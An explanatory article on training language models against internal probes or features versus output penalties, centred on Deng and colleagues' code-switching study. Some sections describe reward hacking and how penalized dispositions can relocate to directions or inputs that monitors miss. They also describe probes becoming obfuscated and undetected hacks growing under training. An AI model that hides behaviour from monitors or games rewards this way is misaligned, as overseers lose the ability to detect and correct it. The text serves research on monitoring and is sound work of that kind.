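# Penalizing a concept inside a neural network versus penalizing it in the outputs

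## What does it mean to penalize a concept inside a network or in its outputs?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text, then train it further to behave as they want. Part of this further training penalizes unwanted behaviour by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to make that behaviour less likely. Most penalties are based on the text the model produces, but some are based on the network's internal activity and so act on the concept behind the behaviour.

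A language model sometimes slips into Chinese while answering a question in Thai. Linguists call alternating between languages code-switching, and in a chatbot it is a defect because the user may not be able to read the answer. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, counted such slips in five models and found them most common in Thai and Arabic answers. They also found that a pattern of internal activity specific to Chinese grows stronger over the tokens just before the switch. A trainer can therefore penalize Chinese in the outputs, through the probability the model assigns to Chinese tokens, or inside the network, through the strength of the Chinese pattern while the model is writing Thai. Both penalties target the same defect, but they may produce different models.

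### Activations, directions, probes and features

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, layers pass information through a running sum, a vector that each layer reads and adds to.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed vector $\phi$ in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, the projection $\phi^{\top}h$ of an activation $h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding $\phi$ to $h$ or subtracting it changes what the model writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Known counterexamples include concepts spread over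 several interacting subspaces.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) built theirs by having a small model, Gemma-3-1B, respond to toxic comments. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over each response and fitted a logistic regression to separate toxic responses from harmless ones. They repeated this ten times on different sets of 500 samples. The average cosine similarity between the ten probes was surprisingly low, at 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A probe's direction is therefore probably not the only one that can be used to read the concept.

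A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Its training minimizes

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation and $z$ lists the strength of every direction in the set. The squared term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the other term keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is active and work out what it stands for. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept is a feature. Deng and colleagues found their Chinese features by simple arithmetic: for each SAE direction they took its average activity on Chinese text, subtracted its average on other languages, and kept the directions at the top of the list.

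With these pieces the two penalties on the Thai answer can be written down. The output penalty adds to the ordinary training loss the term

$$\beta\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V_{\text{zh}}}p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

which is the total probability of all Chinese tokens $V_{\text{zh}}$, averaged over the $T$ positions of the answer. The internal penalty adds

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s\in S_{\text{zh}}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(h)-\alpha\big)\Big],$$

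where $f_s(h)$ is the strength of the Chinese feature $s$, and $\alpha$ is that feature's usual level in text of the language at hand, here Thai. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the penalty applies only when the feature rises above its usual level. Deng and colleagues did not simply set $\alpha$ to zero, because the usual level can itself be negative. Neither penalty applies to training examples in Chinese. The model should still write Chinese for a user who wants it, and the target is the unrequested switch.

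### Three ways to train a model further

The RLHF Book, a textbook on this stage of training, distinguishes instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The usual algorithms differ in what the trainer must supply.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes example answers and raises the probability of each successive token in them. Its loss is a smooth function of the weights, so SFT can calculate the gradient and use it to change every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Any other smooth quantity can be added to this loss, which is how both penalties on Chinese are applied.

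Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimization (DPO) the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The loss falls as the model $\pi_\theta$ makes the preferred answer $y^+$ more probable relative to the rejected answer $y^-$, with both probabilities measured against those of a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The formula has no term for how anyone decided which answer was better.

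In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers and a reward function scores each one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, $(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, using the group's mean and standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used 16 prompts with 16 answers each at every step. If all 16 answers to a prompt incur the same penalty, subtracting the group's mean cancels it, and the model learns nothing from the penalty.

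### What the penalty measures and how it acts

"Training on internals" covers methods that differ in what the trainer measures and how the measurement reaches the weights. Steven Byrnes's essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) uses "interpretability-in-the-loop ML training" for any set-up in which a readout of a network's internals feeds into the loss or the reward. The readout can be anything that turns activations into numbers, from a linear probe to a team of researchers who pause the model and rate its state by hand. This definition requires the measurement to come from the internals but leaves largely open how it reaches the weights.

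Wong and colleagues vary the detector and how it is used in training separately. They study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured. To detect it, they use either a probe on the activations or a judge, which is a language model that scores the written answer. Either detector can be used to apply a penalty proportional to its score, to apply a fixed penalty when the score exceeds a threshold, or to drop flagged answers from training.

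Filters can also be applied much earlier, to the text a model first learns from. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that lack medical knowledge. They used SAE features of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, to label medical tokens in a sample of documents. They then used those labels to train a classifier that needs little compute, and excluded the tokens it flagged from their new models' training. Other filters use only the text itself, such as the blocklist O'Brien and colleagues (2025) applied to training documents.

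| How the measurement acts | Measured in activations | Measured in text or token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable loss term | Strength of Chinese features (Deng and colleagues) | Probability of Chinese tokens (Deng and colleagues) |
| Number added to the reward | Probe score for reward hacking (Wong and colleagues) | Judge's score for reward hacking (Wong and colleagues) |
| Ranking of answers | Toxicity probe picks the DPO pairs (Wehner and Fritz) | Toxicity classifier reads the text and picks the DPO pairs (Wehner and Fritz) |
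| Filter on training data | Labels from SAE features (Rathi and Radford) | Blocklist (O'Brien and colleagues) |

The methods in the table differ in how directly they change the activations. A loss term does so most directly. Its gradient passes through the probe or feature into the layers below, so each update contains explicit information about how to change the activations to lower the score.

A reward carries less information, because the training procedure receives only a number for each answer. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, uses the typical form, reward minus $\lambda\psi$, where $\psi$ is a probe's score. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) builds the score of a "shortcut" direction into the GRPO advantage, and Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* uses probes as the reward signal to reduce hallucinations. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues,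 2026) gives the theory behind such corrections. RL usually includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, which makes the best possible policy proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Subtracting $\lambda s(x,y)$ from the reward, where $s$ is the concept's score, therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(-\lambda s/\beta)$ before rescaling. Answers that score high on the concept become rarer, but the formula doesn't describe what happens inside the network that produces them.

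That derivation assumes the score $s$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, which is true if the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. Changes in the trained model's activations then cannot change the score of a given sentence. Many experiments work this way, as Wong and colleagues note, but their own probe reads the model that is being trained. The same sentence can then receive a smaller penalty once the network represents it differently, and they observed such shifts even though no gradient passed through the probe.

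A probe that only ranks answers measures the inside of the network but trains its outputs, which makes ranking the case most likely to mislead. Wehner and Fritz sampled five answers per prompt from the untrained model and scored them with their probe. The answer with the lowest toxicity score became the preferred one, and the answer with the highest became the rejected one. They then trained the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. All the scoring was done before training began, and the loss depended only on the probabilities of texts. They also ran an SFT variant that adds the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss, with the gradient flowing through the probe. Both methods count as "probe-based training", but a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

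Some set-ups occupy two cells. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) uses a single probe both as a differentiable term and as part of the reward in one arm of its experiment. Other methods fall outside the grid because they penalize nothing. Bhalla and colleagues describe two that supply the unwanted concept during training, either through a prompt or by adding its direction to the activations, so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

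### Suppression, removal and relocation

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of inputs, including inputs that never occurred in training. A stray Chinese word in one Thai answer is an event, and the readiness to produce such words is the disposition. Four terms are worth keeping apart from here on:

- **Disposition**: the tendency itself, as opposed to any single instance of it.
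- **Suppression**: a fall in the measured behaviour, whatever its cause.
- **Removal**: the disposition is gone. It does not appear on new inputs, and under brief retraining it returns no faster than in a model that never had it.
- **Relocation**: the disposition persists, but other directions carry it or other inputs bring it out.

Suppose that after training, no Thai answer in the test set contains a Chinese character. The model may have lost its tendency to switch into Chinese. The tendency may also survive along directions that the penalty did not cover, too weak to show on these prompts, or the model may still switch on prompts unlike the ones in the test. The score is zero in all three cases because it is an average over a fixed list of prompts. The third case is plausible because Deng and colleagues tested on benchmark questions, 1,150 of them in Thai, while the users of the DeepSeek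 model whose complaints they cite saw Chinese particularly in longer responses.

A low reading on the penalized feature does not show that the concept is gone either, since the concept could have moved to another direction in the network. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, a model's declining of a request. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but this does not show that the network represents refusal only along that direction. Training on the penalty also encourages the network to use other representations. The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* favours such research, but still describes anything added to the loss as a challenge to gradient descent to find a way round it. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they cannot tell whether DPO with a probe eliminated toxic reasoning or left toxic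 representations behind harmless text.

Rathi and Radford's experiment shows how much a model's behaviour can differ from its disposition (here an ability). They compared filtering, which removes medical tokens before training, with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on medical text towards a random vector. The RMU models predicted medical text worse than the filtered models did, so by that measure RMU had worked better. Rathi and Radford then trained all the models on medical text and counted the tokens each needed to match an ordinary model. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many as the filtered model. The filtered model is the closest available stand-in for one that never learned medicine, so by this comparison RMU had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

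## Where can a penalized disposition go?

A toy model with two numbers, which doesn't describe a real network, shows how a penalty can suppress a feature without changing the behaviour. Suppose a disposition has strength $a+b$, where $a$ lies along a direction that a probe monitors and $b$ along one that nobody monitors. The later layers respond only to the sum, so shifting strength from one direction to the other doesn't change the behaviour.

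### A model with two numbers

Take first a task that rewards the disposition, as when cheating on a coding test earns full marks. A task loss of $(1-a-b)^2$ has this property, because it is zero when the disposition is at full strength, $a+b=1$. An internal penalty of weight $k$ on the monitored direction makes the total

$$(1-a-b)^2+ka^2 .$$

At the minimum both derivatives are zero. The derivative with respect to $b$ gives $a+b=1$. The derivative with respect to $a$ then reduces to $2ka=0$, so $a=0$ and $b=1$. The probe reads zero, but the behaviour is as strong as it would be without the penalty. The solution does not depend on the weight $k$, so a heavier penalty gives the same result.

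Reaching this endpoint takes time. If $k=1$ and gradient descent starts from $a=1$ and $b=0$ with small steps, the penalty shrinks $a$, which weakens the behaviour, and the resulting task loss pushes $b$ upwards. The behaviour's total strength falls to about 0.73 and then climbs back to 1. Anyone who evaluated the model near the minimum would conclude that the penalty had partly worked.

This setup does not penalize moving to $b$, which may be unrealistic. A second probe might monitor $b$, or a term that keeps the model close to its starting point might discourage the move. With an added penalty $cb^2$, $a+b$ approaches $1/(1+c)$ as $k$ grows without limit, so once the penalty on the monitored direction is heavy, the result depends mainly on $c$. The limit is one half at $c=1$ and about 0.91 at $c=0.1$.

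An output penalty depends on what the model writes, and so on the sum $a+b$. The total loss becomes $(1-a-b)^2+m(a+b)^2$, which is smallest at $a+b=1/(1+m)$, or one half when $m=1$. Shifting strength from $a$ to $b$ leaves this loss unchanged. But the penalty applies only to inputs where the trainer computes it. If the network can distinguish those inputs from others, only the task loss applies to its behavior on the rest, and the disposition stays at full strength there.

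If we drop the task loss and minimise $a^2$ alone, again from $a=1$ and $b=0$, the disposition disappears. $a$ shrinks to zero, and $b$ never moves because the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero everywhere. This good outcome depends on where $b$ starts. If it had started at 0.3, it would have stayed there.

### Two predictions

The model gives two predictions to hold against the experiments:

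1. Internal penalties risk relocation across directions, and output penalties risk relocation across inputs.
2. Relocation is worst where the task still rewards the behaviour.

Trainers compute an internal penalty on a finite set of texts, as they do an output penalty, so it isn't guaranteed to work on other inputs. The argument for it is that the network may represent the concept with the same internal direction on many inputs, so weakening that direction on some of them would also weaken it on the others.

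Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prove a result of this kind for a two-layer linear network. An encoder turns the input $x$ into activations $Wx$. A fixed projection $P$ deletes the directions that encode an unwanted property $x_\bullet$ of the input, which is the limit of a very strong internal penalty. A linear readout $w$ then makes a prediction from what is left. If $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that prediction, the encoder's weights for the unwanted property change at the rate

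$$\dot W_\bullet=-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\,x_\bullet].$$

The vector $Pw$ is the part of the readout that survives the deletion, so the property grows back along a direction the readout already uses. Regrowth starts immediately because the right-hand side does not depend on how much has regrown. In a simulation, the correlation between the property and one coordinate of the readout's input rose from 0.02 to 0.61. The factor $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_\bullet]$ measures how much the property would help reduce the remaining error. If it would not help, the factor is zero and nothing regrows, which is the prediction about reward in algebraic form.

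Fel and colleagues tried finding and deleting the new direction as well, recomputing the deletion at regular intervals in a small nonlinear network. When they did this every ten steps or fewer, a linear probe could barely detect the property, but the network still used it. Accuracy right after a fresh deletion was 0.80, while the most the network could reach without the property was 0.652. A small nonlinear probe recovered the property almost perfectly, because it had survived as a product with other variables, which no single direction captures. This was one run of a toy network, but it means that $b$ need not be a direction.

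One experiment suggests that a disposition may relocate across inputs, although the trainers supplied good answers instead of penalizing bad ones. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) further fine-tuned such versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Even after all 10,000 examples, models that passed the standard questions still gave harmful answers when the prompt contained code-related cues.

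Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar effect. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) asked for answers formatted as a Python string. But the insecure examples kept rewarding bad behaviour on code-like inputs throughout training, so the 22.3% fits either prediction. The two-stage experiment is a cleaner test because its later chat data did not reward the behaviour on any input. The effect of that data seems not to have extended to the inputs where the behaviour remained.

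### A probe in the loss

Both predictions are about where training ends up. Which way it goes first depends on how the measurement reaches the weights.

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, put the probe in the loss. A linear probe scores each token's activation as $z(h)=w^{\top}h+w_0$, and a positive score indicates harmful content. With one such probe, the loss over the tokens $T$ of the answers the model has just written is

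$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\big(0,\;1+z(h_t)\big).$$

The penalty is zero once every token's score is at or below −1. Until then, by the chain rule, each token scoring above −1 contributes $w^{\top}\,\partial h_t/\partial\theta$, divided by $|T|$, to the gradient. The update pushes the activation along $-w$ and can do so without changing the text. In the two-number model, it pushes only on $a$.

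The essay *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) predicts that training a network against a probe fails. It argues that a behaviour like reward hacking depends on circuits all over the network, which gradient descent changes slowly, whereas the probe reads a single direction, which gradient descent can easily rotate a little. Libon and colleagues found a similar result with a frozen probe, as activations crossed the probe's boundary but harmfulness stayed high. The behaviour did change when they refitted the probe after every update.

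The frozen probe's failure is hard to reconcile with the prediction about reward, because nothing in the training objective directly rewards harmful answers. Apart from the probe loss, the objective contains only a term that keeps the model close to the original on benign exchanges. That term may preserve a general tendency to comply, which also applies to harmful requests. Or the probe's direction may never have accounted for much of the behaviour, so that $b$ was large from the start.

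An experiment by Fel and colleagues gives some support to the latter. They trained an image classifier on birds whose backgrounds predicted the correct label, and penalized its reliance on the background along each of two directions. The first was the average difference between activations for land and water backgrounds, and the second came from a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced images. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 90% with the average difference and about 80% with the probe, so a direction that detects a concept well is not necessarily the best one to penalize.

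### A probe in the reward

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward over the answers $y$ that the model might write to a prompt $x$:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y),\qquad R(y)=r(y)-\lambda s(y),$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $s$ the probe's score. Treat $s(y)$ for now as a fixed number for each answer. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

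This is the policy-gradient formula. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) derive it in general form in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* and point out that it needs only sampled values of the reward, not the reward's derivative. GRPO uses a version with the advantage in place of $R(y)$.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) build their argument on this property in an appendix to *The Obfuscation Atlas*. The probe's score affects the update only through the reward, a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The update doesn't contain the derivative of the probe's score, so no term pushes the model towards writing the same answer with different activations. The penalty can, however, make answers that the probe scores highly rarer. The argument covers policy-gradient methods with a scalar reward, including the RL algorithms commonly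 used for language models.

Suppose two sampled answers both earn a task reward of 1, and the probe flags one of them, which incurs a penalty of 0.5 and lowers its reward to 0.5. The flagged answer then has an advantage of −1 and the other has +1, so training makes the flagged answer less probable and the other more probable. The calculation does not determine which activations would have avoided the flag.

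If the probe reads the model in training, its score also depends on the weights. The exact gradient of $J$ then has a further term,

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

Policy-gradient training omits this term because it treats each sampled score as a constant. Letting gradients flow through the probe restores the term.

Fel and colleagues isolated the effect of such a gradient. They first trained two models to avoid harmful answers, using a loss computed on a frozen copy, whose gradient reached the trained model only through its token probabilities. They then repeated the training with an added probe loss whose gradient ran through the model's own activations. They measured how well the original probe still separated harmful answers from safe ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding the probe loss lowered this score from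 0.82 to 0.67 for the Mistral model and from 0.84 to 0.74 for the Llama model. These are single runs, but the scores changed in the direction the formula implies.

### What selection among answers can still do

The argument rules out one route but not others. The weights that determine which answers are likely also compute the activations, so every update to those weights disturbs the activations. Fel and colleagues write that leaving out the gradient through the probe "does not freeze the reader". Taufeeque and colleagues saw activations drift in RL even without a probe penalty, whereas Wong and colleagues attribute the shifts they observed to the reward penalty itself.

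Byrnes's essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* describes a design that would avoid the most direct form of this problem. The system would store beliefs and desires separately, so that the probe could read the beliefs while the reward updated only the desires. Language models don't have this separation, and Byrnes thinks that training them this way in a straightforward manner is almost certainly a bad idea.

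He added in a footnote that even his own design has a gap. A system may have two ways of being deceptive, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. No gradient creates the undetected one, but if it arises by chance, it gets more reward, and training makes it more common. Training can also build on a half-formed version that gets a little more reward.

The effect of reward hacks that a probe misses depends on how common they are and what competes with them. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a hypothetical example of 32 answers at the start of training, 16 of which an accurate probe flags as reward hacking. Very few of the other 16 will be hacks that the probe missed, so training mostly reinforces honest answers. This holds for the first few steps, but missed hacks may become more common later.

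A rough calculation shows why. Suppose half of a model's answers are initially hacks and the probe misses 5% of those, so missed hacks are 2.5% of all answers. Missed hacks and honest correct answers earn 1. Honest wrong answers earn 0, as do caught hacks, because the penalty cancels their reward. The best possible policy weights each answer's original probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, here with $\beta=0.25$. If 20% of the honest answers are correct, missed hacks end up as 18% of all answers. If only 1% are correct, they end up as 52%. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, but the model can earn less reward honestly in the second. The hacking relocates here through a change in which answers the model writes, while the network represents any given answer as before.

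Something similar happens in image generation. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) used policy gradients to train a fast image generator to match a slower one. Their reward was the similarity between the two models' images according to frozen image encoders, and no gradient passed through it. Some changes to an image barely affect what the encoders compute, so they barely affect the reward. Once other changes stop improving the reward, the generator drifts in these ways. The researchers therefore use a separate measure of image quality to decide how long to train.

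Trainers can reduce the pressure. *From Rebound to Remedy* subtracts $\alpha\max(z_i,0)$ from the reward, where $z_i$ is an answer's score relative to the others in its group. An answer already below average gains nothing by scoring lower, which removes one incentive to drive the score down for its own sake. If a frozen copy of the model scores the answers, the model being trained also can't lower its penalty by drifting. Answers that the probe misses still go unpenalized, just as answers missed by a judge that reads only the text would.

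## Does penalizing a language feature stop unwanted code-switching better than penalizing the words?

Penalizing the language feature worked better in the one experiment that compares the two directly. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned five models with each penalty, and the feature penalty left fewer unwanted switches than the token penalty in all 30 settings they tried. But the margin ranged from large to negligible, and the advantage may come from a stronger training signal rather than from acting on a concept.

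### What the Chinese feature does

For each feature $s$, an SAE computes a pre-activation, $f_s(h)=w_s^{\top}h+b_s$, and then replaces negative values with zero. Deng and colleagues use the pre-activation because its negative values still carry information about where the activation lies along the feature.

They tested whether the rise of the Chinese feature before a switch helps cause it. At the token just before the first Chinese one, they subtracted a multiple $\lambda d$ of the feature's direction $d$ from the final-layer activation and let the model continue. Larger multiples prevented more switches, while subtracting the English feature had little effect. They also ran the reverse test on 100 answers that contained no Chinese. Adding the Chinese feature at a random token induced switches, while adding the English feature rarely did.

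This is good evidence that the feature influences the next token, but weaker evidence that the switch originates there. After the last layer, the model does little except turn the activation into a score for each token. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the score of token $v$ as $h\cdot e_v$, where $e_v$ is that token's output vector. Subtracting $\lambda d$ therefore changes the score by $-\lambda\,d\cdot e_v$. Any direction that points the same way as the output vectors of Chinese tokens would pass the test, even if earlier layers had already caused the switch to Chinese. Deng and colleagues think that earlier layers also contain the feature, which would explain why the final layer needs such a large subtraction. Large subtractions can damage other abilities, so the team moved the correction into training.

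Language also seems to be an easy concept to locate. Deng and colleagues compared the top Chinese feature from six SAEs that differ in size and sparsity. The cosine similarities were typically above 0.85, far higher than those among Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes. The two comparisons differ, but a trainer who penalizes a Chinese feature has less reason to worry that the direction is arbitrary.

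### Why the threshold is an average

The feature penalty applies only when the feature exceeds its average in the language being written, and that average can be negative. Suppose the Chinese feature averages −3 in Thai text. A threshold of zero would not penalize a rise to −0.5, although that is far above normal for Thai, while a threshold of −3 would give a penalty of 2.5.

The average threshold reduced code-switching more than the zero threshold did. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate of switching to Russian was 0.57% after plain fine-tuning on the larger dataset, 0.90% with the zero threshold, and 0.22% with the average threshold. In Qwen3-1.7B, the rate of switching to Chinese was 0.49% with the zero threshold and 0.22% with the average. Deng and colleagues also tried penalizing the model when the feature for the intended language fell too low, but this worked less well.

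### The two output-side rivals

One rival is the token penalty, which adds the total probability of the unwanted language's tokens to the loss. The other is GRPO with a reward for staying in one language, which comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model. An earlier version of that model had mixed English and Chinese in its written reasoning. DeepSeek therefore added to the reward the fraction

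$$r_{\text{lang}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually declined during RL without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left math scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

Deng and colleagues applied the same reward after supervised fine-tuning, using 10,000 samples across ten languages and eight answers per prompt. Their models switched languages far less often than the one DeepSeek was correcting, which puts GRPO at a disadvantage. If 0.74% of answers contain a switch to Chinese, only about 6% of groups of eight contain at least one. In the other groups, any difference in reward comes from something else, such as English names and technical terms.

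### The rates

For each of Chinese, Russian and Korean, Deng and colleagues built one training set of about 210,000 examples and one of about 110,000. They then put benchmark questions in three other languages to each model, sampled eight answers per question and counted every answer with even one character in the unwanted script. These are the percentages of such answers after training on the larger sets:

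| Model | Switch to | Plain fine-tuning | GRPO | Token penalty | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Chinese | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| | Russian | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| | Korean | 3.45 | 3.44 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Chinese | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| | Russian | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| | Korean | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
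| | Russian | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| | Korean | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| | Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| | Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| | Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| | Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The feature penalty clearly worked best at reducing Gemma-2-2B's switches to Chinese. GRPO did not reduce them, and the token penalty barely did. The results for Qwen3-8B's switches to Chinese were nearly tied. The difference between 0.70% and 0.66% is about 11 answers out of 27,568, which could be due to chance.

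The 30 settings together are more convincing than any single row. In the median setting, the feature penalty left about half as many switches as the token penalty. GRPO beat the feature penalty twice, on Korean in Llama-3.1-8B with the larger dataset and on Russian in Qwen3-8B with the smaller one (0.06% against 0.07%), so the paper's statement that the method "consistently outperforms GRPO" is slightly too strong. The rates are also more reliable than the percentage changes beside them in the paper. For Qwen3-8B, the paper lists a fall from 0.96% to 0.70% as 14%, but it is 27%.

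The feature penalty did little harm to general ability on average, but it slightly lowered translation scores. Deng and colleagues ran seven standard tests in each setting, and scores moved by several points in both directions under every method. Averaged over the 30 settings, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose by 0.5 points with the feature penalty and 0.1 with the token penalty, relative to plain fine-tuning. The BLEU score, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation, fell by 0.6 points with the feature penalty and rose by 0.2 with the token penalty. Most of that fall comes from a few settings, the worst being Gemma-2-9B with the Russian features penalized, where the score dropped from 30.5 to 22.9. One would expect suppressing a language to harm translation, but the averages don't show which language pairs got worse.

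### Is the advantage really about concepts?

The token penalty may be a weak opponent. Take a position in a Thai training example and let $P$ be the total probability of all Chinese tokens there. The correct next token is Thai, so ordinary cross-entropy already pushes down the score of each Chinese token $v$ with a gradient equal to its probability, $p_v$. The gradient of the token penalty is

$$\beta\,p_v(1-P).$$

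When $P$ is small, as it is almost everywhere in clean Thai text, this is nearly $\beta p_v$. The penalty therefore adds $\beta$ times the push that plain fine-tuning already supplies. If $p_v$ is one in a million, both pushes are tiny.

The feature penalty, by contrast, pulls the Chinese feature down with the same force whenever it is above its average, however improbable a Chinese token is at that point. Since the threshold is an average, the feature will exceed it on a large share of ordinary tokens. Training therefore works against the tendency to switch to Chinese long before the model comes close to producing a Chinese character. A zero threshold exempts many of those tokens, which would also explain why it works less well.

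An output penalty could have the same property if it were based on $\log P$ and applied only when $\log P$ rose above its usual level in Thai. Its gradient with respect to the Chinese scores would then total $1-P$, which is close to 1. Deng and colleagues did not run this control. They also describe a search for the best weight $\lambda$ on the feature penalty, but they give no value for $\beta$ and describe no search for it. Some of the feature penalty's advantage could therefore come from a steadier gradient and better tuning.

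The feature penalty also tends to work best where it is most like an output penalty. When Deng and colleagues penalized a single layer, the results were generally best near the final layer and worsened towards earlier ones. Lowering the Chinese feature near the final layer is almost the same operation as lowering the scores of Chinese tokens. Penalizing several layers together worked better than penalizing one, so including earlier layers seems to help somewhat. But the main results use only the top two features in each of the last two layers, where the two kinds of penalty are similar.

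### Was the tendency removed or moved?

Deng and colleagues report no relearning test and no retrained probe, and they did not look for the tendency in other directions or on other kinds of prompt. Their results show suppression but rule out few of the possible explanations for it.

The tendency to switch languages is unlikely to have moved entirely to unpenalized directions. If it had, as in the two-number model, the rate of switching would not have fallen. Part of the tendency may still have moved there or stayed where it was. Penalizing several Chinese features worked better than penalizing one, as we would expect if several directions carry the tendency.

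It is harder to judge whether the penalty moves code-switching to other inputs, but the training data is mildly encouraging. In the larger Chinese dataset, the feature penalty applied to 113,276 examples that were not in Chinese. Of these, 100,000 were in English and only 3,000 were in the test languages, Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, yet switching in those languages still fell. This fits the argument that one internal direction serves many inputs, although the loss formula, as written, averages over languages and so gives extra weight to those with few examples. The token penalty applied to the same examples and reduced switching less.

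The model might also have started switching to a different language instead. Each rate counts only one script, so a model that switched to English instead of Chinese would score zero.

*Language Confusion Gate* shows that a low rate of code-switching is weak evidence that a model has lost its disposition to switch. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network that uses the model's final activation at each step to block tokens from scripts it classifies as out of place. On a translation test, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, although the model's weights, and therefore its own disposition, were unchanged. Such a small intervention is enough because, at the points where Qwen3-8B could switch, a token in the right language was among the three most probable 99.29% of the time. A penalty that slightly shifts the token scores could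 therefore suppress most switches without removing their cause.

### A feature that is too broad to penalize

The same group returned to the method a year later in *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which released SAEs for seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its code-switching figures for the two Qwen3 models exactly match the earlier ones, so they are not a replication. The paper adds a case in which the team decided against a feature penalty.

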